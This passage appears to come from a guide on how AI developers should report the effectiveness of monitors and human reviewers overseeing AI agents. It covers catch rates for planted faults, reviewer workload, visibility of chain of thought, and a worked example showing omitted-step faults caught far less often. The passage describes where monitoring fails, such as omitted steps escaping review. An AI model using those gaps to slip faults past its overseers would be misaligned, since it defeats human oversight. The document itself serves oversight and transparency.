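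The most important figure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The developer should report this separately for false statements and omitted steps, because reviewers who catch most false statements may still miss many omitted steps. It should also report how many sound cases the reviewers rejected.

Time per case is useful only if the report shows how it varies. If reviewers spend an hour on each of ten alerts and ten seconds on each of 90 others, the average is about six minutes, which is far from the time spent on any of them.

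The developer should state how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, what other work they do and what deadlines they face. A catch rate measured in a trial with 10 cases a day may not hold at 60.

The developer should also tell readers of the claim whether reviewers could see the full chain of thought, the record of actions, and evidence that came from neither the agent nor the monitor. It should also list what it withheld from outside evaluators.

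If a monitor chooses which cases people review, the claim about human review has to cover the monitor as well. Imagine a developer that plants 200 faults in its agents' sessions, 50 of them with an omitted step. The monitor flags 180 of the 200, and the reviewers recognise 144 of those, including 20 with an omitted step. Together, the monitor and reviewers catch 72% of the planted faults but only 40% of those with an omitted step. The developer could truthfully say that trained staff review every alert, and nobody outside the company would learn either percentage.

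If the reviewers also open 1,000 unflagged sessions at random and find nothing wrong, the rate of faults missed by the monitor is probably below one in 330, assuming the reviewers overlook nothing. Ten million such sessions could still contain about 30,000 missed faults.
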